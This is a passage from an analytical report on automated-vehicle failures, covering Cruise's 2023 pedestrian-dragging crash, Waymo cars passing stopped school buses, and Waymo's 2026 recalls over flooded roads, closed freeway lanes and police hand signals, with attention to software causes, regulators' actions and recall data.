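| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi, now at 19.1 mph, begins to brake and steer right |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| +0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| +1.78 | It comes to a stop |
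| +1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath, and reaches 7.7 mph |
| +3.8 | The traction control reacts because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| +5.8 | A mismatch between the wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
| +8.8 | It comes to rest, about 20 feet from its first stop |

The Nissan's driver fled. The woman survived with severe injuries.

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too. Such drivers typically need two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and would have needed a little over a second more to stop, but only 2.9 seconds were available. A computer can react faster, and Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided her by commanding the brakes at any time up to 0.78 seconds before the impact. This gave it about two seconds to act after the Nissan hit her, which is hard to reconcile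 with Exponent's other conclusion that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to what the Nissan did. Koopman, in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), argues that the robotaxi had several possible ways of avoiding the first impact.

The robotaxi had been tracking the woman for more than half a minute and had correctly classified her as a pedestrian. As the Nissan approached her, the software's predicted paths for her and the car were consistent with a collision. But the software checked these paths only for conflicts with the robotaxi's own path, and at that moment there were none. The planner did not account for the possibility that a collision in the next lane could throw somebody into the robotaxi's lane.

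### Why the car pulled over

After the impact, the robotaxi's collision-detection system used the object's last tracked position to estimate which side of the car had made contact. Tracking of the woman had become intermittent within a second of the Nissan hitting her. When the robotaxi reached her, she was lying on the road, and the lidar sensors that supplied the system detected only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The system therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, although the front bumper had hit her. Under Cruise's rules, the car was supposed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person, but to pull over after this kind of side impact, which counted as less severe.

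Cruise's system got the pedestrian's position wrong. Losing the label "pedestrian" did not matter as it might have in Tempe because, as Exponent notes, Cruise's rules treated every non-vehicle object as a possible person when choosing how to respond to a collision.

The car moved again only because of a second mistake. It had stopped in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end, but the digital map mislabelled the edge of that lane. The software therefore did not treat the spot as a stopping place, and the car set off after less than a tenth of a second, too soon for anyone to have checked.

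Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor collision, because a car stopped in a live lane may be hit from behind and blocks other traffic, including ambulances. Cruise designed the manoeuvre to bring the car to a minimal risk condition away from moving traffic. But moving the car lowers the risk only if nobody is underneath or right beside it, and the software could not confirm that after the car hit an object it had not tracked properly.

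The two possible errors also differ greatly in severity. A car that stops after a harmless scrape briefly blocks the street, but one that drives on after running somebody over can kill them. Since the software could not rule out a person under the car, staying put was the better choice even if most side impacts are trivial. In Exponent's view, an alert human driver would have noticed an impact of some kind and would not have driven on without finding out what it was. Koopman suggests that the car could have waited for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to move.

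The woman's feet and lower legs were in view of one of the car's cameras the whole time the car dragged her. The software detected the legs briefly but never classified or tracked them. The car eventually stopped because one rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the monitoring software treated as a vehicle fault.

### A common event and an improbable one

Uber's engineers had not designed the software to allow for jaywalking, which happens on city streets every day. They could have found the omission by checking the design against a list of what people do on roads, or against the operators' own reports. Once they had added jaywalking to the design, they could have tested it as often as they liked. More test driving would also have helped, if anyone had compared what the cars encountered with what the software allowed for.

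Test driving would have helped Cruise much less. For its crash to happen again, a pedestrian would have to stop in the next lane, a driver would have to hit her without braking, and she would have to fall in front of the robotaxi in a position that hid most of her from the lidar. By the company's count, this was the first time one of its cars had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. A fleet many times larger could drive for years without meeting the same sequence again.

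The sequence was improbable, but any car that hits a pedestrian may end up with the person underneath. This had happened in Tempe, where the impact pushed Herzberg under the Volvo and she came to rest 75 feet further on. Cruise needed a rule that the car should stay where it is after any impact with something that might be a person, until somebody has checked. It could have written that rule without foreseeing the Nissan's part in the crash. The rule does not depend on the software correctly identifying the kind of collision, which it is least likely to do when the collision is unusual.

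In both crashes, the decisive error was in the rules engineers had written for handling uncertain perception. In every driving system, sensors sometimes fail to detect people and classifiers sometimes change an object's label. When Uber's system changed a person's label, it discarded the data it had on their earlier movement. In the Cruise crash, a poor estimate of position was enough to make the car start moving again.

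Cruise responded with a software recall, formally notifying the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), of a safety defect. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) states that the car might pull over after a collision when it should stay where it is. The recall covered 950 vehicles. Cruise had already updated its supervised test cars and would repair the driverless ones before they returned to service (NHTSA, 2023). According to its summary of the inquiry, NHTSA was also investigating whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians in general, after two reported crashes and two public reports of cars edging towards people on crossings.

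### What Cruise told the regulators

A defect of this kind might have interrupted Cruise's service for a few weeks, but the way Cruise reported the crash did the company far more harm.

Early news reports blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan, and Cruise's executives spent the night trying to correct them by showing journalists a video that ended before the robotaxi hit the woman. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer told colleagues in Cruise's internal chat that the car had moved after the impact. When one of them asked whether the pedestrian had been under it at the time, he replied, "I believe so". Contractors who monitored the cars remotely seem to have known this almost at once, according to Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), but nobody told the staff handling the crisis.

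Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees, including some of those who briefed officials later that day, knew about the dragging before the meetings. In meetings with the San Francisco mayor's office, NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles, Cruise's staff played or tried to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging, then waited for questions without describing it aloud. Poor internet connections probably kept officials in three of the meetings from seeing the video properly.

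The Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen only part of the video and had learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars, and two days later the company stopped its driverless fleet nationwide. The law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found no evidence that anyone had set out to mislead them. That finding is limited because the firm was working for Cruise and General Motors, did not interview the officials, and could not establish which video the department had seen.

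In June 2023 General Motors repeated a forecast that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030, Insurance Journal (2023) reported. By the end of that year the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, had resigned, and Cruise had dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had opened inquiries, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise resumed supervised driving on 14 May 2024, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis seven months later.

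## Waymo and stopped school buses, 2025 to 2026

Cruise's robotaxi did further harm after stopping because it tried to get out of the way of traffic with a woman underneath it. Waymo's cars have made a related mistake around school buses. Many slowed or stopped for a bus that was picking up or dropping off children, as the law requires, but then drove past while its red lights were still flashing. The incidents caused no reported injuries, but they continued after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a second inquiry to find out why.

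### A simple rule that is hard to apply

Drivers in all 50 American states must stop for a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The stop arm is a small hinged stop sign that swings out from the driver's side, and some buses have two. Some also have a crossing control arm, a long bar that swings out from the front bumper so that children walk far enough ahead for the bus driver to see them. Texas law requires drivers to stop and remain stopped.

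Koopman points out that a school bus's stop arm means "stay stopped" when it is out and means nothing when it is folded back. The rule is the same for every driver and a learner can pick it up in a minute, but it conflicts with much of what an automated driving system (ADS) has learned from the rest of its driving. Like a road worker's handheld sign, the stop arm is an exception to the habit of stopping and then going. In School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for the Austin school district in Texas, describes Waymo cars that treated a bus like a stop sign and some that did not stop at all.

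Cars also normally drive around stopped buses, as they do with city buses all day. On a school bus, a few small flashing lamps and a folding sign mean that traffic must stop instead, and a single camera image may catch the lamps between flashes.

On a road with no central barrier, oncoming drivers must also stop for a school bus, even if it is several lanes away. Where there is a barrier, the rule for oncoming drivers varies by state. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo whether its cars' approach to school buses varied from place to place. It defined an incident as passing a bus that is starting to extend its stop arm, is loading or unloading, is just finishing, or has its arm out for any reason. A car therefore has to recognise when a stop begins and ends, and the wait in between has no fixed length.

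Other drivers are a poor guide to when a driverless car should stop for a school bus, because many pass illegally. Hafezizadeh says Austin used to have 10,000 to 12,000 illegal passes a year and still has a little over 7,000. The car also cannot safely judge for itself that the road is clear, because a child may step out from behind the bus, where neither a driver nor a sensor can see them.

### From an Atlanta video to a recall

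NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the Atlanta station WXIA broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car, with nobody inside to supervise it, approached from a side street on the right of the bus and stopped. It then turned right to clear the front corner of the bus, turned left across its front, and drove down the road past its left side. On the way, it passed the crossing arm, close to children who were getting off, and then the stop arm.

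NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week by then, so the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

Austin put cameras on all 519 of its school buses in 2024, and in November 2025 the district told Waymo that it had documented 19 illegal passes since the school year began. In one of them, the car went past moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. Atlanta's schools reported six cases, the latest on 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* points out that Atlanta's reports depended on somebody catching a car passing a bus illegally. Austin's higher count may therefore be due in good part to its cameras,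 and other cities may have missed violations.

In a letter on 5 November, Waymo told the Austin district that software updates were in place, but the rollout only began that day and took until 17 November to reach every car. The district counted five more violations after the letter, and some of the cars involved may not yet have had the update.

On 20 November the district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Four days later the head of NHTSA's defects office also wrote to Waymo, asking whether it had stopped driving at those hours, had a fix or planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

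On 5 December, Waymo announced that it would file a recall but would not suspend service, Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the November updates had improved the cars "to a level better than human drivers", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025).

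Koopman suggests that Waymo could have taken steps short of a shutdown, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using the online software that tracks school buses to keep its cars away from them. He adds that a person who broke this law dozens of times would probably have lost their licence, whereas state regulators took no visible action against Waymo.

### Making way for the bus

Waymo explained the defect in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the remedy, so the filing only documented the November update.

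The fault came from a feature that is normally helpful. Waymo designed its cars to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. If a car is standing where a bus needs to turn, for example, it should move. Around a stopped school bus, the feature could go wrong as follows:

1. The car slowed or stopped for the bus.
2. The prediction software estimated what the bus and other vehicles intended to do.
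3. From that estimate, the system concluded that it might be in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle.
4. It gave clearing the way precedence over staying put, and drove on while the lights were flashing or the arm was out.

The feature was older than the behaviour. According to Waymo, the behaviour first appeared with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Software engineers call it a regression when a change to one part of a program breaks something elsewhere that used to work.

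The first event Waymo traced to the defect was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to send out a fix before the next scheduled release. The new software no longer treated making way for other vehicles as more important than staying stopped for a school bus. It also included other, unspecified improvements to how the cars drive around buses.

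Waymo said that no collisions resulted when its cars passed stopped school buses, and that the cars' sensors for detecting pedestrians were working normally at the time. Working sensors reduce the risk to a child in plain view, but they do much less for a child hidden by the bus, whom the stopping rule exists to protect.

The August date also matters for judging Waymo's earlier safety record. Koopman argues that if the behaviour was new that autumn, the company's many earlier safe miles were driven by different software and did not predict how the cars would act around school buses. If the behaviour was older, he asks why Waymo had not found it or dealt with it. Waymo's account implies that it was new, but the Atlanta schools date their six cases from May onwards, and the August release cannot have caused any that happened in May.

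### Seven buses in a car park

In early December, Hafezizadeh also offered Waymo the Austin district's buses and car park for further tests. Waymo brought two cars, and he supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. For four hours, his staff did whatever Waymo's people asked. He told School Transportation News that, unfortunately, Waymo had "another two or three violations" after that.

Koopman warns that training a system on an edge case may fail to fix it, and cites a March 2026 WIRED article about the session. The session is rather weak evidence for this. Waymo would have needed time to turn four hours of recordings into tested software, so violations in the following weeks may have involved cars whose software had not yet been updated using those recordings.

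The session was also better suited to improving perception than to fixing the defect Waymo had just reported, which was in how the car decides whether to keep waiting. Seeing seven kinds of bus from many angles, with the lights on and off, could help a perception system that has trouble recognising the signals. But on the road, a car has to make that decision with commuters in the oncoming lanes and impatient drivers overtaking, and a car park has neither.

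### East Oltorf Street, 12 January 2026

The best-documented violation happened about two months after the update. At 7:55 a.m. an empty Waymo car was heading east on East Oltorf Street in Austin, which has two through lanes in each direction and no barrier between the two directions. A westbound school bus had stopped in its right-hand lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. It was light, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

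The NTSB reconstructed the incident from video. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then overtook the bus in the next lane. The Waymo sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. While it waited, another car passed on its right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. Besides the Waymo, five vehicles passed the bus, all of them ordinary passenger vehicles.

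This failure differed from the one in the recall. Nothing in the investigators' account suggests that the Waymo moved to get out of the bus's way. It stopped before any other vehicle did. Its software was uncertain, so it requested help from a human agent, as designed, and the agent gave the wrong answer. The NTSB has not said what the agent could see or why they gave that answer. If they could see several cars driving past the bus, that may have contributed to the mistake.

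The software was also partly at fault. In good light, it could not determine whether a bus with two extended stop signs had its signals on, and it then treated a single agent's "no" as enough to go. Koopman illustrates the danger with a traffic light. A car that asks for help because it can't identify the light's colour also can't detect a wrong answer. But Waymo could design its cars to be more cautious with a "no" than with a "yes". A car could ask a second agent, or wait until its own cameras detected that the stop arms had folded, since another minute's delay matters very little when the car is empty.

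Two days later Austin reported another Waymo violation, involving a bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB released its preliminary account in March and had not determined a probable cause as of September 2026. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months from the start of the investigation, which would mean 2027 or early 2028.

### The recall query and the count

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to examine whether an earlier recall worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles and replaces an inquiry from October 2025. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the agency said most of the incidents it had identified took place after November 2025, when Waymo had reported that every affected car had the fix. NHTSA now wants to establish what caused the later incidents, as Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo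 robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* also reports. It has not concluded that the fix failed, but the query could lead it to demand another recall.

NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, and the public figures come from several bodies that counted different things. NHTSA's summary lists eight citations from the Austin district, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the filing. Atlanta's total had risen to nine by January 2026, Education Week (2026) reported.

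| Date of count | Place | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Nov 2025 | Austin | 19 violations | Topka, citing the district |
| 1 Dec 2025 | Austin | 20 citations | CBS News |
| 10 Dec 2025 | Everywhere Waymo drives | 12 citations that Waymo linked to the defect | NHTSA |
| Dec 2025 | Atlanta | 6 violations | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution |
| Mid-Jan 2026 | Austin | 24 violations | School Transportation News |
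| Jan 2026 | Atlanta | 9 violations | Education Week |
| Nov 2026 | Austin | 8 citations in NHTSA's summary | Bot Mutiny |

Without a total, "most" is hard to interpret. About nine weeks passed between the broad deployment of the faulty release and the end of the update's rollout. Even if the update had halved the rate of violations, most of them would have come after the rollout once more than 18 school weeks had passed. With a larger fleet, it would have taken fewer weeks.

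Austin's school district documented 19 violations in about three months of term up to 20 November, or about three every two weeks. It had counted five more by mid-January, or about one a week after allowing three weeks for holidays. The rate may have fallen, but the numbers are too small to be sure, and a fix that worked well should have reduced it much more.

It is not settled whether Waymo's cars were better or worse than human drivers at stopping for school buses. Waymo says they were better. Koopman estimates, in what he calls a back-of-the-envelope analysis, that they were perhaps ten times worse. Austin's 7,000 illegal passes a year came from a whole city's traffic, and Waymo had only a small share of the cars, so a fair comparison needs the number of times each kind of driver came upon a stopped school bus. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for that figure for each of its vehicles.

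### Why the fix did not hold

The best-supported explanation is that the update corrected one cause and left others. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, but by then it had received 20 in Austin alone. At least eight must have had another cause, or one that Waymo had not yet established. Hafezizadeh's description also supports this explanation. The recall concerned cars that slowed or stopped and then set off again, but he also saw cars that never stopped. On East Oltorf Street, the immediate cause was a person's wrong answer, which no change to the planner's priorities would have prevented.

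Koopman also suggests, in what he labels speculation, that end-to-end learning makes sophisticated behaviour easier to obtain but bad behaviour harder to remove. To stop a car from passing a school bus, engineers have to find examples that will shift the behaviour, retrain the model, and check that they haven't disturbed anything else, because they can't simply look up the rule responsible and change it. He thinks such a system would struggle in just this kind of rare situation, which has its own driving rules.

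This is plausible, because Waymo trains a large model end to end, but there is little public evidence for it. Waymo described the defect as a conflict between two goals, and said it had identified the cause within weeks and changed which goal came first. That sounds more like a fault engineers could locate than one they couldn't trace inside a model, although the recall report does not say how they made the change. Koopman himself says the question is still open, and that he is not trying to anticipate the NTSB's findings.

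Testing may also have been too limited to catch the remaining faults. The rollout began six days after the committee's decision, following what Waymo called successful validation. Suppose a car wrongly passes one in every 500 stopped school buses it meets. To show with 95% confidence that an update had brought the rate below that, Waymo would need about 1,500 encounters without a violation. It can produce that many in simulation, but simulations test only the situations that somebody thought to include. A test of whether the car stays put when it infers that it is blocking a bus would not show what happens when a remote agent gives it the wrong answer.

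### No citations since March

Waymo responded to the new inquiry that it had "made significant improvements to vehicle behaviour around school buses" and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters. It also said it would answer NHTSA's questions and would welcome more discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time, according to Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*.

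The claim about citations comes from Waymo alone, and schools were closed for a good part of the period. Citations also miss any violation that nobody records. Still, the period includes much of the spring term and the first months of the autumn term, and Austin had cameras on every bus. At the winter rate of about one violation a week, the district should have caught around twenty. If it caught none, the cars' behaviour there has probably improved a great deal, or Waymo has changed where and when they drive.

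That improvement would have come months after the update that was supposed to provide it. Waymo has not said publicly what it changed in the meantime. NHTSA's query, which covers both the November remedy and the causes of the later violations, should help establish that.

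## Closed lanes, flooded roads and police hand signals: Waymo's recalls of 2026

As with school buses, Waymo's cars drove on when they should have stopped at flooded roads, closed freeway lanes and junctions where police officers direct traffic. The company filed four recalls with NHTSA over these failures in 2026. In the flood case, the car drove into the hazard even though its software had detected it. On freeways, some cars failed to recognise a closure, and others may have recognised it but given priority to a different hazard. At a junction, a car stopped for an officer, then set off again after losing sight of them.

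### Water across a 40 mph road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio, Texas. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". The flood swept the car away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*.

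Waymo's definition of the defect covered only higher-speed roads, where its cars might slow but not stop when they detected a flooded lane that could be impassable. The company left the form's section on the cause blank. The definition suggests that the cars responded differently on slower streets, possibly because a car that stops on a fast road in heavy rain may be hit from behind. Stopping for all water on the road would also strand cars all over a city during a storm.

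Slowing down makes sense in shallow water, where the main danger is losing grip at speed. It helps much less in deep or fast-moving water, which can carry away a slow car too.

A human driver can't see the bottom of a flood either, but can infer its depth from clues such as hidden kerbs and lane markings, water halfway up a signpost, or a car ahead that has turned back. People also get this wrong, and some drown after driving into floods, so human drivers set a lower standard here than in the other recalls. Still, the software had already identified the water as possibly impassable, which was reason enough to stop.

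Koopman uses a flooded road as an example of a condition far outside the training data. In San Antonio, the system detected the unfamiliar condition but responded to it incorrectly. Training it on more pictures of floods would not necessarily have changed that response.

### Ramp signs in Phoenix, cones near San Francisco

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), as amended by Waymo on 2 July, lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix and into planned freeway roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes to improve how the cars identified and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

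The company said that in the May events the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had wrongly given priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Better perception would help with the first problem, but a car that recognises a closure and enters it anyway needs different priorities, as in the school bus recall. For example, if traffic ahead is braking and merging into one lane beside an empty, coned-off lane, a planner that gives most weight to keeping clear of other vehicles could rate the closed lane as the safest path.

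Elliot Slade was riding home to San Francisco with his fiancée in May when their Waymo sped through a construction zone and police chased it. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, he describes merging lanes, cars "all over the place", construction signs, lights, and police in the distance, and says the car then sped up.

Any of those cues would lead a human driver to expect a closure. Drivers also treat a row of cones as a continuous barrier, even where the gaps are wide enough to drive through, because they know somebody put the cones there to keep traffic out. An empty lane beside a queue also suggests a closure, since other drivers would be using the lane if it were open. A planner that mainly searches for free space may treat the gaps and the empty lane as room to drive.

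The June remedy addressed both causes. New software improved the recognition of freeway construction zones, raised their priority relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to better identify planned roadworks and to let remote staff do more for a car that had entered a closure.

Waymo began installing the software on 16 June, began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, and finished the update by 29 June. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return on 29 July, so the company may have driven on freeways without paying passengers for the month in between.

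### Eleven more closed lanes

The cars were entering closed lanes again by October. Waymo's second freeway recall, 26E086, lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, Rivers reports. In the first eight, the cars failed to identify lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an account of the filing in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. On 6 November, Waymo tightened the limits on where its cars could drive. Three days later, three cars drove into a coned-off work zone, and Waymo added further restrictions on 10 and 11 November. It reported no collisions or injuries in the eleven incidents.

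Waymo recorded 13 such events in 38 days in the spring and 11 in 40 days in the autumn. This is only weak evidence that the June remedy achieved little, because Waymo has not published how many closures its cars handled correctly in either period, and it expanded its Californian service area in August.

The events also came in clusters, with 15 of the 24 falling on three days. Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently, but cars running the same software are likely to repeat a mistake at the same closure until somebody intervenes. Several cars could therefore misread the same set of cones and drive towards road workers on the same day.

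According to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, California's Department of Motor Vehicles gives a slightly different chronology, in which three Waymos entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. That would place them among the first eight incidents. Either two groups of three cars made this mistake within five days, or the accounts give different dates for the same event.

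### A rolling roadblock on Interstate 280

On 6 November, a Waymo in San Francisco came up behind a traffic break, a closure that moves along the road. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that one or more patrol cars switch on their lights and zigzag slowly across all the lanes, holding traffic back so that people further along can remove debris or deal with a crash. The Waymo tried to overtake the patrol cars and briefly drove onto the shoulder before officers blocked it. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), a reposted news article, adds that several officers had to use their cars to keep it back.

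Hogan had never heard of a traffic break when he moved to California, and his first one confused him. He had no specific rule to apply, but he inferred from the patrol car's flashing lights and its swerving across the road that the officer probably didn't want to be passed, so he slowed down and stayed behind.

The June remedy may not have covered this situation, because it improved the response to emergency vehicles only "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone". The officers on Interstate 280 were holding traffic back for debris, so a car following them might not have detected a construction zone. Maps and closure schedules would not have shown the closure, because the officers created it on the spot.

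The department barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, for both testing and passenger service. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. The department noted that this had continued after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed 18 May. Waymo could still operate on other streets. Freedom Bunker reports that rules adopted in April let the department restrict part of a driverless fleet's operations, a milder option than suspending a company's permits, as it did with Cruise.

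### An officer hidden by traffic

The hand-signal recall, 26E087, began with a collision on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police were directing traffic. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, an Italian account of the filing, gives the sequence:

1. An officer signalled to an approaching Waymo to stop, and it stopped at the line.
2. Cross traffic passed in front of the car and temporarily hid the officer.
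3. The junction appeared clear, and the car drove into it.
4. It collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces what is probably a report of the same crash, although the copy omits the day of the month. The report describes a Waymo in Austin that stopped at a junction where officers were directing traffic, moved off after the cross traffic cleared, and was in a collision with a passenger car. It lists a speed of 8 mph and no injuries.

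According to Tiền Phong, Waymo found that the system did not fully maintain an officer's instruction while the officer was temporarily out of view. The company has not linked any other collision to the fault.

A human driver knows that an officer's signal to stop applies until the officer changes it or leaves. If a lorry passes between them, the driver keeps waiting, because the lorry doesn't change the officer's instruction. The driver can also infer that a junction that looks clear may not be, since the officer may see approaches that the driver cannot. In this crash, the other vehicle came from a hidden approach.

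The car had recognised the signal, so training it on more images of hand signals would probably not have prevented the crash. It needed to store the instruction and keep applying it when it couldn't see the officer. Engineers also have to decide when the instruction should end. If it never expires, the car may stay at the line long after the officer has left. It could end when the officer gives a new signal, when the car has a clear view of the officer's position and nobody is there, or when a remote assistance worker confirms that the police have left. Waymo has not said publicly which conditions it uses.

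Hogan raises further cases that this rule would not settle. For example, someone who is not a police officer may wave the car through a red light, or an officer may direct it onto a road where it is not allowed to drive. The second case has become more likely now that Waymo's cars have to stay off freeways.

Waymo began sending out updates for the hand-signal fault in mid-September, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, and finished on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The fleet therefore drove for about four months after the crash before any car received the update. AutoSpies attributes the late filing partly to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control.

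### Narrowing where and when the cars drive

In the flood and freeway cases, Waymo first narrowed the cars' operational design domain, which it could do much faster than repair the software.

| Recall | Vehicles | Interim limit on driving | Software remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26E026, flooded roads | 3,791 | From 20 April, extra limits where and when faster roads might flood | In development when Waymo filed the recall |
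| 26E035, freeway roadworks | 3,871 | Freeway driving restricted from 19 May | Installed 16 to 29 June |
| 26E086, closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Tighter limits from 6 November, then no freeway driving | In development at the end of November |
| 26E087, police hand signals | 4,488 | None reported | Installed from mid-September to 6 November |

Waymo imposed the flood restrictions on the day of the incident, using weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps. Such tools could keep cars off a low-lying 40 mph road during heavy rain but let them use it on a dry day. Engineers can apply these restrictions without making the car better at judging water or taking on the risks of retraining a model.

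The method works only if the company can predict where and when the hazard will appear. Weather forecasts and maps of low ground give some warning of floods, and highway authorities schedule many lane closures in advance. But a crew may start early, close a different lane or set up after a crash. The three incidents on 9 November happened after Waymo had already tightened its limits, which suggests it could not reliably separate risky freeway driving from the rest. Waymo then excluded freeways altogether.

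Police officers directing traffic are even harder to avoid. They appear wherever a traffic light fails, a crash blocks a road or a concert ends, and avoiding them would mean avoiding ordinary city streets. This may be why nobody reported any limit on driving while Waymo prepared the hand-signal update. Waymo had to improve how the cars responded to police signals, and the cars kept driving with the fault until it finished.

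Narrowing the domain also has drawbacks. Engadget points out that losing freeways in California could change the routes, length and price of many trips. Cars on city streets move more slowly but encounter more junctions and pedestrians, so the change does not remove all the risk it is meant to reduce. While Waymo's driverless cars stay off freeways, they also gain no experience of closed lanes. The company may still test on freeways outside California with human safety drivers, who could intervene while it collects examples.

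Interim limits can also last a long time. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter to Waymo dated 11 May, noted that the company had not supplied the final flood remedy and required an amended report describing it. Waymo does not appear to have published that report since. The interim restrictions may have kept its cars out of floods, but they don't show whether a car would now stop if it met one unexpectedly.

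### Are the recalls routine?

Waymo called the November recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. It has also said that such a recall is notice that it intends to fix a software fault and doesn't take the cars off the road.

The law partly supports this description. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains that American manufacturers must notify NHTSA when they decide that a defect affects safety, even if they have already repaired every vehicle. Before that 2025 recall, Waymo's cars had hit chains, gates and similar barriers in at least seven low-speed crashes. Waymo had finished updating the fleet months before it filed the recall.

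The number of recalls is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a fleet is. A company that investigates minor incidents and reports defects promptly will have more recalls than one that does neither. Waymo's cars also had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by IIHS, an American insurers' research institute. Neither the flood recall nor the closed-lane recall followed a collision with another road user.

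The hand-signal recall fits Waymo's description most closely. The company found a specific fault behind one collision, changed the software and then filed the recall notice. Hogan expects robotaxis to keep encountering unfamiliar social situations and engineers to keep solving them one at a time, "recall by recall", much as people learn to drive.

The freeway recalls are harder to call routine. Waymo made operational changes after the Phoenix events, but a month later its cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area. It then updated the software, and cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. By November it had tried closure information, better recognition, different priorities and tighter limits, but California still judged the cars too dangerous for its freeways. These repeated repairs suggest that Waymo had been fixing how the cars handled particular kinds of closure without giving them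 a reliable general way to recognise that people had closed a road.

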